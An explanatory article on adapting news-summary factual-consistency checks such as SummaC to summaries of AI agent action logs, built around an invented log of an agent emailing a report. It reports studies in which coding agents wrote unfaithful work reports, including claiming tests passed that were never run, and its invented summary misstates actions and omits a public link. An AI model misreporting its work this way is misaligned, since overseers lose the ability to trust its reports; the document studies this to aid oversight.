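# Adapting text-summarization factual-consistency metrics to action-log summaries

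## Action logs, their summaries and factual consistency

An action log is a time-ordered record of what a person or an AI agent did on a computer and what resulted. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can click, type, run commands and send messages to carry out a task. Software can now summarize such a log in a few sentences for the user, but the summary can be wrong. Researchers had the same problem earlier with automatic summaries of news articles and built checks for it, including the entailment method that Laban, Schnabel and colleagues presented in *SummaC* (2021) and the question-answering method QAGS. No published study appears to have run either method unchanged on logs of computer actions. Any judgement of how well they would work on such logs has to combine direct evidence about agents with inference from news text, and the inference is less reliable.

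### What a log holds, and why people read something else

Each entry in a log is an event. A full event has four parts: who acted, what they did, what they acted on, and the result. Real logs often omit some of these. Abb and Rehse (2022), in *A Reference Data Model for Process-Related User Interaction Logs*, compared twelve ways in which researchers record clicks and keystrokes. Six attributes appeared in more than half of them: the type of action, the screen element acted on, that element's place in the interface, the application, any text the user typed, and a timestamp. Neither the actor nor the result is on that list. Only a few of the logs identified the user, which is understandable when one person uses the machine but leaves a real gap when a person and an agent share it. Abb and Rehse's own model adds a user, who may be a computer, and an optional field for the state of a screen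 element. It can also link a click to a task such as logging in. None of its standard fields records the reason for an action.

Logs of AI agents tend to be richer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Each log lists, in order, the agent's tool calls, which are requests to read a file, edit it or run a command, along with the target of each call. The software around the model writes these entries as the calls happen. The agent itself writes a plan beforehand and a report at the end, and a researcher can check both against the log as an independent record.

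The obvious reason to read the report is that the log is much longer. The median session in that study had 59 actions, while the median report made four claims, or checkable statements. Reports referred to about one action in eleven. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve people supervise a web-browsing agent. Most found its step-by-step trace verbose or repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final result. Even a patient reader may struggle with the log because the evidence for a single decision is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files, as Sun, Yan and colleagues point out in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026). The report therefore becomes the main account of the work, but in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026)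 found an unfaithful claim in 37% of the 435 reports they annotated.

AI developers also read summaries of computer use to look for abuse. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic has a model summarize each interaction and then summarize the summaries for human reviewers. Staff who compared the summaries of individual interactions with the originals rated 96% of the summaries at least mostly accurate (nothing invented) and 98% sufficiently complete (nothing important missing).

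A separate model writes Anthropic's summaries by reading the record afterwards, whereas a coding agent reports on its own work. Error rates for one kind of text may therefore not apply to the other.

### An invented example

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Dana the Q3 report. The log, which is invented, has eight events.

| Event | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Agent | Opens Q3.xlsx |
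| E2 | Agent | Changes cell B14 from 4200 to 4800 |
| E3 | User | Types "Draft" in cell C2 |
| E4 | Agent | Exports Q3.pdf |
| E5 | Agent | Emails Dana the PDF, which fails because the attachment is too large |
| E6 | Agent | Creates a link to the PDF that anyone can open |
| E7 | Agent | Emails Dana the link |
| E8 | Agent | Deletes Q3_old.xlsx |

The user then receives this summary, also invented:

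- S1: "The agent opened the Q3 report and corrected a figure."
- S2: "It marked the report as a draft."
- S3: "It emailed Dana the report as a PDF attachment."
- S4: "It deleted an outdated file to free up space."

The actor in S2 is wrong, since the user typed "Draft". S3 presents a failed action as done. The deletion in S4 happened, but nothing in the log supports the stated purpose. The summary also omits the public link in E6, which is probably what the user would most want to know about. S1 is the most accurate, but "corrected" implies that 4200 was a mistake, and E2 shows only a change from one number to another.

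### Consistent with the source, or true

A summary is factually consistent when its source supports everything in it. Many researchers call this faithfulness. It differs from factuality, the term that *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses for whether a text is true of the world.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example. A BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London did not state the year of the election. The journalist's one-line summary and one of the automatic summaries both added the correct year, 2016. By the strict definition, that date is an error because a reader with only the article could not confirm it. Laban and colleagues would class such a summary as accurate but inconsistent.

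Researchers disagree about whether a summary may include information its source doesn't support. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept additions that are true and improve the summary, but in their sample more than 90% of the material from outside the article was wrong. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of the unsupported content they examined was true, and argued that it can give readers useful background. For action logs, the strict definition, which rejects any unsupported addition, seems better. A news reader can look up the year of an election, but someone who reads that an agent deleted a file to free up space can usually check that only in the log.

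Agent reports contain cases similar to the 2016 one. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand, the report claimed "All tests pass", but the agent had only run text searches over the test files and had never run the tests. The tests might well have passed if run, but the claim would still lack support.

A summary can also be faithful to the log and still be false. One participant in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. A faithful summary of that log would have repeated the error, and comparing the summary with the log could not have revealed it.

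### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

Much of the automatic checking relies on natural language inference, a task in which a system receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how the hypothesis relates to the premise. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines three possible answers. The premise entails the hypothesis if a reader can infer the hypothesis from it. It contradicts the hypothesis if a reader can infer the hypothesis's negation. Every other pair is neutral. Inference here is looser than in formal logic, because an ordinary reader of the premise only has to conclude that the hypothesis is very probably true.

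Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected about 570,000 such sentence pairs. They showed workers the caption of a photo and asked for new captions that were definitely true of the photo, possibly true, or definitely false. If the original caption describes two dogs running through a field, "There are animals outdoors" follows from it, a caption about puppies running to catch a stick is neutral, and one about pets sitting on a couch contradicts it.

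To use this on a summary, a checker takes the source as the premise and the summary, or a piece of it, as the hypothesis. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, sort errors by the label that results. An intrinsic error contradicts the source, and an extrinsic error is neutral to it. In their example the source puts an earthquake north of the Italian city of Lucca. A summary that moves it to central Italy commits an intrinsic error, and the seven deaths it adds are extrinsic. (The source also mentions no immediate reports of injuries, so a stricter reader might call the deaths a contradiction. The border is not sharp.)

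In the invented log, E8 entails the deletion described in S4 but is neutral about the wish to free up space. A single sentence can therefore contain two claims with different labels, and a checker that gives the whole sentence one label will not distinguish them.

Judging that two sentences contradict each other assumes that they describe the same event. In an example from Bowman and colleagues, one sentence reports that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. These are contradictory only if both are about the same sinking. The assumption is mostly safe for captions of a single photo, but less so for logs, because agents repeat actions. E7, the email with the link, contradicts S3 if S3 is about that email, and is neutral if S3 is about another one. Settling this requires E5, which records the failed attachment. Similarly, the user typing "Draft" doesn't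 strictly rule out S2, because the agent could have marked the report as well. S2 is ruled out because the log is supposed to be complete and contains no such event. News articles offer no comparable guarantee, since a reporter leaves out most of what happened.

### Support and coverage

A checker can look in the log for evidence of each claim in the summary (the support direction) or look in the summary for each important event in the log (the coverage direction). Laban and colleagues make this distinction among question-answering methods, describing those that generate questions from the summary as precision-oriented and those that generate them from the source document as recall-focused.

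Support checks cannot detect that the summary omits the public link, because they test only the claims a summary makes. If S2, S3 and S4 were deleted, the remaining summary would pass almost any support check while giving the user almost no information. Measuring coverage requires someone to decide first which events matter, since a summary that mentioned every event would repeat the log. If the list is E2, E6, E7 and E8, the example summary covers two of the four (the changed figure and the deletion). If the routine steps E1 and E4 are added to the list, the same summary covers three of six.

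### Measuring a checker

To find out whether a checker is any good, researchers compare its verdicts with those of people. Suppose people have read 100 summaries and judged 10 inconsistent and 90 consistent. A checker goes over the same 100 and flags the ones it classes as inconsistent:

| Human verdict | Checker flags | Checker passes |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent (10) | 8 | 2 |
| Consistent (90) | 18 | 72 |

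Plain accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, here 80 out of 100. A checker that passes every summary would score 90. **Balanced accuracy** corrects for this by averaging the share of correct verdicts on inconsistent summaries with the share on consistent ones. The checker in the table gets 8 of 10 and 72 of 90 right, both 0.80, so its balanced accuracy is 0.80. The checker that passes everything gets 0 and 1, which average to 0.50, no better than random guessing. The correction matters in practice because datasets differ widely in their share of consistent summaries, from 6.6% to 90.6% in the six that Laban and colleagues pooled.

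**Precision** is the share of flags that are right: 8 of 26, or 0.31. **Recall** is the share of inconsistent summaries that the checker flagged: 8 of 10, or 0.80. Where a study treats "good" as the positive label, this recall is the negative recall, the share of human-rated bad cases that the automatic judge also rated bad. If a checker has a balanced accuracy of 0.80, more than two-thirds of its flags can be false alarms, which matters when a paper reports only balanced accuracy.

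**F1** combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and is low if either is low. Here it is 16/36, or 0.44. The same calculation for the consistent summaries gives 0.88. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.66.

Some checkers give a score instead of a verdict. **Correlation** then measures how closely the scores rise and fall with human ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. For example, people might rate four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4, while the checker scores them 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. Pearson's correlation multiplies each rating's distance from the average rating by the matching score's distance from the average score, then adds up the products, which gives 1.0. Dividing this by the square root of the two sums of squared distances multiplied together, √(5 × 0.26) = 1.14, gives 0.88. Spearman's correlation uses only the rank order, in which the checker has swapped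 the middle two summaries, and comes to 0.80. Neither correlation depends on the overall level of the scores, so adding 0.2 to every score would leave both unchanged but let more bad summaries past any fixed cut-off.

**Cohen's kappa** asks how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich supply a real case. They used a language model to decide whether a session's log supported a claim in the report, then judged 99 of those claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. Both called 29 claims supported and both called 26 unsupported, so they agreed on 55 of 99, or 0.56. By hand, 36 of the 99 counted as supported; the model accepted 66. Two judges who handed out verdicts at random in those proportions would both answer "supported" 24% of the time and both "unsupported" 21% of the time, for a chance agreement of 0.45. Kappa is the agreement above chance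 divided by the most there could have been:

(0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. A kappa of 0.185 is poor by any of the conventional labels for values in between. Most of the disagreement was over claims that the model accepted and the human coding rejected. There were 37 of these, while the reverse was true for 7 claims.

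People do not always agree either. Bowman and colleagues had five annotators label each of about 57,000 sentence pairs and computed Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but allows more than two annotators. Kappa was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral, the label that "to free up space" should receive.

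## Turning log events into sentences a checker can read

Entailment models learn from pairs of ordinary English sentences, such as photo captions. An entry in an action log looks more like `send_email(to=dana, file=Q3.pdf) error=attachment_too_large`. Before a checker built for news can compare a summary with a log, someone has to rewrite each event in plain English, as an event sentence. Question-answering checks have the same problem, and one solution there is to write out a table's cells in a line. The closest precedent for rewriting events this way comes from data-to-text generation, in which software writes prose from database facts.

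### Checking restaurant descriptions against a database

*Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) checks whether a generated text contains all the facts in its input and nothing else. Each fact has a subject, a predicate and an object. For example, two facts about a restaurant might be that Blue Spice has the eating type "pub" and the area "riverside". The generated text "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside ..." leaves out that it is a pub and adds that kids are welcome.

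Dušek and Kasner first use templates to turn each fact into a sentence. Each template is specific to one predicate, so the fact that Blue Spice has the eat type "pub" becomes "Blue Spice is a pub." If a predicate has no template, they use the fallback "The PREDICATE of SUBJECT is OBJECT", which here would give "The eat type of Blue Spice is pub." The sentences then go to RoBERTa, a language model already trained on general entailment pairs, which they use without further training. Given a premise and a hypothesis, it returns probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction, and a check passes if entailment has the highest.

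The check for omissions uses the whole generated text as the premise and each fact in turn as the hypothesis. "Blue Spice is located in the riverside" gets an entailment probability of 0.97 and passes. "Blue Spice is a pub" gets 0.04, so it counts as an omission. The check for hallucinations, meaning content the facts don't support, uses all the fact sentences together as the premise and the whole text as the hypothesis. The text gets an entailment probability of 0.11 because the data contains nothing about kids. The verdict is "omission and hallucination", one of four possible results, and the confidence score is the lowest entailment probability, 0.04.

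In both failed checks, the model put most of the remaining probability on contradiction, although a text that never mentions pubs doesn't contradict "Blue Spice is a pub". This doesn't affect the pass-or-fail result, but it matters to anyone who wants to tell false claims from unsupported ones.

Dušek and Kasner wrote eight templates by hand for the restaurant data and compared them with the fallback alone. The figures are for the simple verdict, OK or not OK:

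| Texts | Correct labels from | Handwritten templates | Fallback only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,230 descriptions by 21 systems | A handwritten script | 93.3% | 87.4% |
| 400 descriptions by versions of one system | Experts | 97.8% | 83.3% |
| 200 descriptions by people | Experts | 70.0% | 64.0% |

Accuracy alone is misleading in the second row. The published precision and recall imply that only 38 of the 400 texts were wrong, so a checker that passed every text would score 90.5%, well above the fallback. Clumsy sentences mostly add false alarms. The metric caught 36 of the 38 wrong texts and raised 7 false alarms with handwritten templates, while with the fallback's clumsier sentences it caught 37 but raised 66 false alarms.

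The same arithmetic for the third row gives 80 wrong texts out of 200. The metric with handwritten templates caught 50 of them and raised 30 false alarms, so it scored 70%, while passing every text would have scored 60%. People vary their wording much more than those systems did. Large language models, which write the summaries of agent logs, also vary their wording, so 70% may be a better guide than 93% to how the metric would do on those summaries. This is a guess from restaurant data, since nobody seems to have run the test on logs.

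Some of the metric's apparent errors were mistakes in the reference labels. Dušek and Kasner reread 100 cases in which the metric disagreed with the label, for the restaurant data and for WebNLG, a harder dataset of general facts on which accuracy was just above 75%. The metric was right in 42 of the WebNLG cases and 45 of the restaurant cases. The script, for example, did not recognize "for all the family" as family-friendly. True accuracy is therefore probably higher than the table shows, but the review left out cases where the metric and label agreed, and both may be wrong in some of those.

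The templates caused 22 of the 100 WebNLG disagreements. One template turned a writer's nationality into "René Goscinny was French people." Another described a novel with "One of the languages of Aenir is English language", and the model rejected the correct text "aenir is written in english" as a hallucination. In the restaurant data, the larger problem was interpreting values. For example, the model did not treat "adult only" as meaning "not family-friendly". Logs contain many values that need this kind of interpretation. If a template prints "with exit code 1", the model has to infer that the command failed.

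### Templates for the example log

Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, which follows a US government security standard, requires each audit record to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of anyone or anything involved. An event sentence needs most of the same information: the actor, action, object, result and time.

Suppose the invented log of the Q3 report also holds a time and a result code for each event. The templates could then look like this:

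| Event | Template | Event sentence |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | At TIME, ACTOR opened FILE. | At 10:02, the agent opened Q3.xlsx. |
| E2 | At TIME, ACTOR changed cell CELL of FILE from OLD to NEW. | At 10:03, the agent changed cell B14 of Q3.xlsx from 4200 to 4800. |
| E3 | At TIME, ACTOR typed "TEXT" in cell CELL of FILE. | At 10:05, the user typed "Draft" in cell C2 of Q3.xlsx. |
| E4 | At TIME, ACTOR exported FILE. | At 10:06, the agent exported Q3.pdf. |
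| E5 | At TIME, ACTOR tried to email OBJECT to RECIPIENT, but failed because REASON. | At 10:07, the agent tried to email Q3.pdf to Dana, but failed because the attachment was too large. |
| E6 | At TIME, ACTOR created a link to FILE that AUDIENCE can open. | At 10:08, the agent created a link to Q3.pdf that anyone can open. |
| E7 | At TIME, ACTOR emailed OBJECT to RECIPIENT. | At 10:09, the agent emailed a link to Q3.pdf to Dana. |
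| E8 | At TIME, ACTOR deleted FILE. | At 10:11, the agent deleted Q3_old.xlsx. |

E5 and E7 are the same action but need different templates, because a verb like "emailed" implies that the email went out. If the log has no result for the action, either template could be wrong, and wording such as "issued a command to email" is more accurate.

Dušek and Kasner's fallback doesn't suit events, which have more than two participants. It would split E5 into separate sentences, such as "The actor of E5 is the agent" and "The result of E5 is failure", which the model would have to recombine. A single-sentence fallback is probably better: "At TIME, ACTOR performed ACTION on OBJECT with result RESULT."

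If the template shortens E5 to "The agent emailed Dana", it no longer contradicts S3's claim that the agent emailed the report as a PDF attachment. Together with E4, the export of the PDF, it looks like evidence for S3. If the template keeps the object and drops only the failure ("The agent emailed Q3.pdf to Dana"), S3 follows from it almost word for word. The omission check also wrongly passes. S3 entails "The agent emailed Dana", so the metric would count E5 as covered even though the summary omits the failure.

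Without its actor, E3 would be written as something like "Cell C2 now contains 'Draft'." That sentence fits the false claim in S2, that the agent marked the report as a draft, as well as it fits what actually happened. Since almost every other sentence has the agent as its subject, a model could easily attribute this change to the agent too. A template that fills an empty actor field with "the agent" is worse, because the false claim then follows directly from the event sentence. Programmers may well be tempted to write such a template, since few of the log formats that Abb and Rehse compared identified the user at all.

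Details that help one check can cause errors in the other. When event sentences are the premise, times and file names do no harm and can distinguish two similar emails. When an event sentence is the hypothesis, the summary has to support every word of it. The example summary gives no times, so all eight sentences would fail as omissions. In a small example of this problem from Dušek and Kasner, a text about Asterix failed because it left out the database tag "comicsCharacter". The obvious fix is to use a second, shorter set of sentences for the omission check, such as "The agent changed a figure in the Q3 report" for E2. The summary covers E1, E2 and E8 when compared by hand with these shorter sentences.

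Even then, the omission check works only if the text should mention every fact. Dušek and Kasner limit it to tasks where that holds, or where someone supplies the chosen facts. A log summary should leave out most events, so someone must first choose which events it should mention. The hallucination check doesn't depend on that choice, but it gives one verdict for the whole text. It would rightly fail the example summary, and correcting S2 and S3 wouldn't change the verdict, because "to free up space" in S4 would still be unsupported.

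It is also unclear whether the metric would work on inputs as long as action logs. It did not make more errors on inputs with more facts, but the longest restaurant example in the paper has only seven facts, while a typical coding session has dozens of actions.

### Writing templates for a real log

Writing templates for eight kinds of event is easy. Real software emits many more kinds, but the work grows with the number of kinds, not the length of the log. In *NLLog*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to turn server logs into sentences that give the component, what happened and how severe it was, then fed the sentences to a classifier that looks for abnormal sessions. One of their datasets had over 11 million log lines but only 44 message templates, 36 of which needed wording written for that dataset. When they used only a fallback that wraps the raw message in a minimal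 frame, the classifier's F1 dropped from 99.82% to 69.50% on that dataset, but only from 97.49% to 97.46% on a second dataset with 481 templates.

Spotting abnormal sessions is a different task from checking a summary, so these numbers don't apply here, but they are a reason to test the fallback on each new kind of log. The system also replaces network addresses and similar identifiers with placeholders. This helps a classifier find patterns, but it would harm summary checking because a checker could no longer distinguish Q3.xlsx from Q3_old.xlsx.

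A language model can help write the templates. *SNAP* (2024), a method for predicting the next step in a business process, uses a model to draft one story template, which people can edit before software applies it to every case in the log. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, Lango and Dušek (2025) had several model-based agents write a whole Python program that turns facts into sentences. The program runs without a language model. Experts read 100 of its outputs and found no hallucinations, but 6% had omissions. When the researchers prompted a model to write the sentences directly, the experts found unsupported facts in 5% of its outputs and smaller errors, such as misspelled names, in 7%.

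Such rates are more serious in event sentences than in product descriptions, where they might be tolerable. An invented detail in an event sentence becomes part of the evidence and can make a false summary pass. Fixed code is also easier to correct. Two software engineers took an average of 9.6 seconds to find the line that had produced a given word, and they repaired all the omissions. However, some of the programs crashed on dates in an unfamiliar format.

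Other researchers use a model to condense the log. In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) extract the action steps from coding agents' logs and have a model fill in four fields: the goal, the context explored, the edits made and the overall path. They instruct the model to describe observable actions without guessing at correctness or unseen reasoning. This rule is sensible for event sentences too, but they tested whether the summaries help predict benchmark scores, not whether each summary matches its log.

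A checker can also skip the sentences. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) uses two large language models to compare each text directly with the structured data and mark the wrong passages. This avoids template errors, but it relies on the models to read the raw fields correctly.

### A structured report with pointers into the trace

The methods so far treat a log as a set of separate facts. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) instead follows a task through the log and records what the agent has reason to believe at each step. Its evidence comes from actual agent traces, so it is more direct than evidence from restaurant data.

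Different agents produce logs in different formats, so software first normalizes each log into a single sequence of steps, each with an action and its observations. An observation has one of six types: user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error or final response. Separating tool inputs from tool outputs matters most, because it distinguishes what the agent wrote from what the environment returned. In the example log, the agent's request to email the PDF is a tool input, and "attachment too large" is a tool output from the mail system.

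A language model then breaks the user's goal into requirements small enough to check one by one. "Send Dana the Q3 report" might yield just one, that Dana has the report. For every requirement at every step, the model proposes answers to three questions:

- Does the agent's next action treat the requirement as met?
- Does anything the agent wrote support it?
- Does anything the environment returned support it?

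Each answer is either "satisfied" or "open", and "satisfied" needs a pointer to the exact action or observation that supports it. Ordinary code discards pointers to entries that don't exist or are the wrong kind. An optional entailment check can test whether the cited text supports the requirement. Without a valid pointer, the status stays open.

Three yes-or-no answers give eight combinations, and fixed code assigns the labels:

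| Support in the trace | Agent acts as if the requirement is met | Agent acts as if it is still open |
|---|---|---|
| From the agent's text and the environment | Fully grounded | Missed recognition |
| From the agent's text only | Self grounded | Missed internal evidence |
| From the environment only | Externally grounded | Missed external evidence |
| None | Ungrounded | Genuine gap |

The gap after E5 is genuine because the agent goes on to make a link, evidently treating the job as unfinished, and the trace contains no evidence that Dana has the report. After E7, the mail system reports success and the agent moves on to deleting a file, so the requirement is externally grounded. If the agent had gone straight from the failed email to the deletion, the label would be ungrounded.

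Vineis and colleagues say behavior matches the evidence in four of the eight labels. These are the three grounded labels, including self grounded, and the genuine gap, where the evidence leaves the matter open and the agent treats it as open. In the other four, behavior does not match the evidence.

Counting self grounded as a match seems too generous for checking summaries, because an agent that never ran the tests but wrote itself a note that they had passed could earn that label. The two-valued status also doesn't distinguish an explicit failure message from silence, since both leave a requirement open. Finally, the labels cover only requirements. The report would list the public link in E6 as an action, but if no requirement concerns who can open the file, no label would draw attention to it.

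To test the reports, an annotator built the same structure by hand for 32 traces of agents answering research questions. A generated report's score is the share of the annotator's requirement entries, across all steps, that it reproduces without discrepancy. The full method averaged 0.816. When the same language model was given the same format and asked to fill in the whole report at once, it averaged 0.061, and 74% of its reports scored zero.

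The gap is large partly because the scoring fails an entry for a single wrong pointer. The baseline was also a small model working in a single pass, so the result supports building the report in checked steps but doesn't show that prompting must fail. Human raters found none of the 32 narratives written from the finished reports unfaithful to the trace, compared with 46% of those the model wrote from the raw trace. All the tasks were question answering, so the study doesn't cover agents that send email or delete files.

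### Events that nobody logged

Scores also varied with the kind of trace. The full method averaged 0.904 on one agent's traces and 0.644 on an older public set, which mostly records the agent's reasoning and has no explicit calls to outside tools. Other differences between the agents may have contributed, but a method that relies on pointers will work less well when the trace contains little to point to. Vineis and colleagues acknowledge that they can explain only what the trace records.

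Ordinary logging settings can cause this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for recording calls to AI models, makes it optional to record message content, including tool calls and their results, and warns that this content is likely to include sensitive data. If a developer leaves the option off, the log may show that a call took place but not what it returned. The standard requires an error field only when an operation fails, so a template has to treat a missing error as success. This is safe only if the logging software reliably fills in the field.

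No template, entailment model or pointer can recover information that the log did not record. If E6 recorded that the agent created a link but not who could open it, the event sentence could not include the fact that the link was public. A summary that called the link private would then be unsupported but not contradicted.

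## Entailment checks: SummaC applied to a log

Once the log's events are written as sentences, an entailment model can compare the log with its summary. The simplest way is to use the whole source as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis. Researchers tried this on news articles before 2021, with poor results. Laban and colleagues describe one attempt in which ranking summaries by entailment score led to more errors, and another in which the models classified summaries as consistent or inconsistent with 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

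The SummaC paper attributes entailment models' poor performance at checking summaries to the length of the texts. These models are mostly trained on pairs of single sentences, while a news article can have fifty sentences. In one of the paper's examples, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a four-sentence article entailed its three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supported the last sentence. SummaC instead compares the texts one sentence at a time.

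### How SummaC reaches a score

SummaC splits the source into M sentences and the summary into N. An entailment model then scores every pair, with the source sentence as the premise and the summary sentence as the hypothesis. The entailment probabilities form a matrix with M rows and N columns. For the same short article, the matrix is:

| Article | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
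|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The zero-shot version of SummaC, which needs no training beyond the entailment model's own, keeps the highest number in each column: 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. Each is the score of the article sentence that best supports that summary sentence. The average of the three, 0.67, is the summary's score. If E(i, j) is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j, then:

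score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(i, j)

A maximum depends on a single score, and entailment models sometimes produce a stray high one, so the trained version uses every score in the column. It counts how many fall into each of 50 equal bins between 0 and 1. With five bins, the first column above becomes [2, 0, 1, 0, 1], because it has two scores below 0.2, one between 0.4 and 0.6, and one above 0.8. A learned convolution, which here amounts to a weighted sum with one weight per bin, turns these counts into a score for that sentence. The summary's score is again the average of its sentence scores. Laban and colleagues learned the weights from 10,000 pairs of articles and summaries, in which software had made the inconsistent summaries by altering consistent ones.

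### Results on news summaries

Across six datasets of news summaries, the trained version of SummaC averaged 74.4% balanced accuracy and the zero-shot version 72.1%. The best earlier method, a question-answering check called QuestEval, reached 69.4%. An entailment model that read the whole article and summary at once reached 61.3%. SummaC processed about 430 articles a minute, compared with 23 for QuestEval.

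The comparison with 61.3% overstates the benefit of splitting, because SummaC also used a better entailment model. A separate test varied only the size of the pieces. A model trained on MNLI, a standard entailment dataset, scored 56.4% on full texts. When the summary was split into single sentences and the article into two-sentence blocks, the score rose to 71.2% in the zero-shot version and 73.5% in the trained one. SummaC's default model, trained on both MNLI and a fact-checking dataset called VitaminC, scored 72.1% on full texts, and its zero-shot version scored the same with single sentences. Its best zero-shot result, 73.1%, came from comparing each summary sentence with the whole article.

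With a stronger entailment model, splitting the source finely thus mattered much less. This is encouraging for logs, because splitting them causes several of the problems below.

SummaC doesn't use the probabilities of contradiction and neutral. When Laban and colleagues added contradiction scores to the trained version, its accuracy fell from 74.4% to 74.0%, and adding neutral scores left it at 74.0%. With two other entailment models, the extra labels raised accuracy by at most one percentage point.

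All these figures depend on the cut-off between consistent and inconsistent scores. Laban and colleagues used labeled examples to choose a separate cut-off for each dataset, so anyone who applies SummaC to logs without labeled examples has to guess it.

### The example log

On the Q3 log, SummaC would compare each of the eight event sentences with each of the four summary sentences, making 32 pairs. The scores below are invented but plausible for a model that responds strongly to shared words.

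| Event | S1: opened and corrected | S2: marked as draft | S3: emailed PDF attachment | S4: deleted to free up space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1: agent opens Q3.xlsx | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| E2: agent changes B14 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| E3: user types "Draft" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| E4: agent exports Q3.pdf | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| E5: email with PDF fails | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
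| E6: agent creates public link | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| E7: agent emails link | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| E8: agent deletes Q3_old.xlsx | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| **Highest** | **0.90** | **0.60** | **0.85** | **0.40** |

The summary's score is (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.85 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.69. S3 scores high because E7 also describes an email to Dana about Q3.pdf. The failed attachment in E5 doesn't affect the result because the maximum keeps only the highest score.

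Deleting S4 raises the score to 0.78. In the news example, deleting the worst sentence raised the score from 0.67 to 0.985, and the summary did improve because the other two sentences were correct. Here the false claims in S2 and S3 remain, and the user no longer learns that the agent deleted a file. A developer who tuned a summarizer to this score would reward it for leaving out events that are hard to verify.

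An average score can stay high despite a serious false claim, because one sentence in a summary of N sentences can lower it by at most 1/N. If nine sentences score 0.95 and a tenth, which wrongly says the agent kept a file private, scores 0.05, the average is still 0.86. The average also weights that sentence the same as one about opening a spreadsheet.

Taking the lowest sentence score instead of the average would expose the tenth sentence. Laban and colleagues tried this, and accuracy fell from 72.1% to 68.8%. One likely reason is that false alarms accumulate. If a checker wrongly gives a low score to 5% of correct sentences, and these errors are independent, a correct summary of ten sentences has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

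The human labels may also have favored the average. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models judge each sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks, then compared those judgments with the human label for the whole summary. The human labels correlated better with the average than with the minimum for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. This could have happened because the minimum is more sensitive to a model's mistakes, but a manual check of 492 sentences suggested that the models were accurate enough to rule that out. They also reviewed summaries that people had labeled faithful but in which all five models had flagged a sentence, and found that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful. A checker that averages can therefore agree well with human labels partly because the labelers overlooked the same errors.

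For a log, it is probably better not to combine the scores. The zero-shot version already gives each sentence's score and the event that score came from, so a reader could see that S3's score came from E7 and check that event in the log.

### Claims that no single event supports

Reporting sentence scores separately doesn't help when the scores are wrong. The sentence "The agent exported the report and sent Dana a link that anyone can open" is true, but supporting it takes E4 for the export, E6 for the access setting and E7 for the email. None of the three entails the whole sentence, so every score in its column should be low, and SummaC would mark a correct sentence as unsupported.

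Laban and colleagues recognized this problem in news summaries that fuse several sentences into one. Comparing each summary sentence with blocks of two article sentences raised their trained version's score only from 74.4% to 74.7%. Fusion is likely to be more common in log summaries, where four claims may describe dozens of actions. Even a single word can depend on several events. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for evaluating agents, includes a checklist that requires the evaluator to count the sources an agent actually opened before accepting that it "cross-referenced" them. Cross-referencing takes at least two sources, so no single event can verify the claim.

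SummaC also ignores the order of events. Shuffling the log would change neither version's score, because a column's maximum and histogram don't depend on order. Suppose the log had a ninth event, in which the agent removes the public link. The sentence "Anyone can open the report" would then be false, but E6 would still support it and give the maximum score. This does little harm in news, where later sentences seldom reverse earlier ones, but agents routinely delete temporary files they created and rerun tests after fixing the code.

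Counts and words such as "all", "only" and "did not" depend on the whole log:

- "The agent sent Dana one email" follows from E7, and it would still appear to if the agent had sent three.
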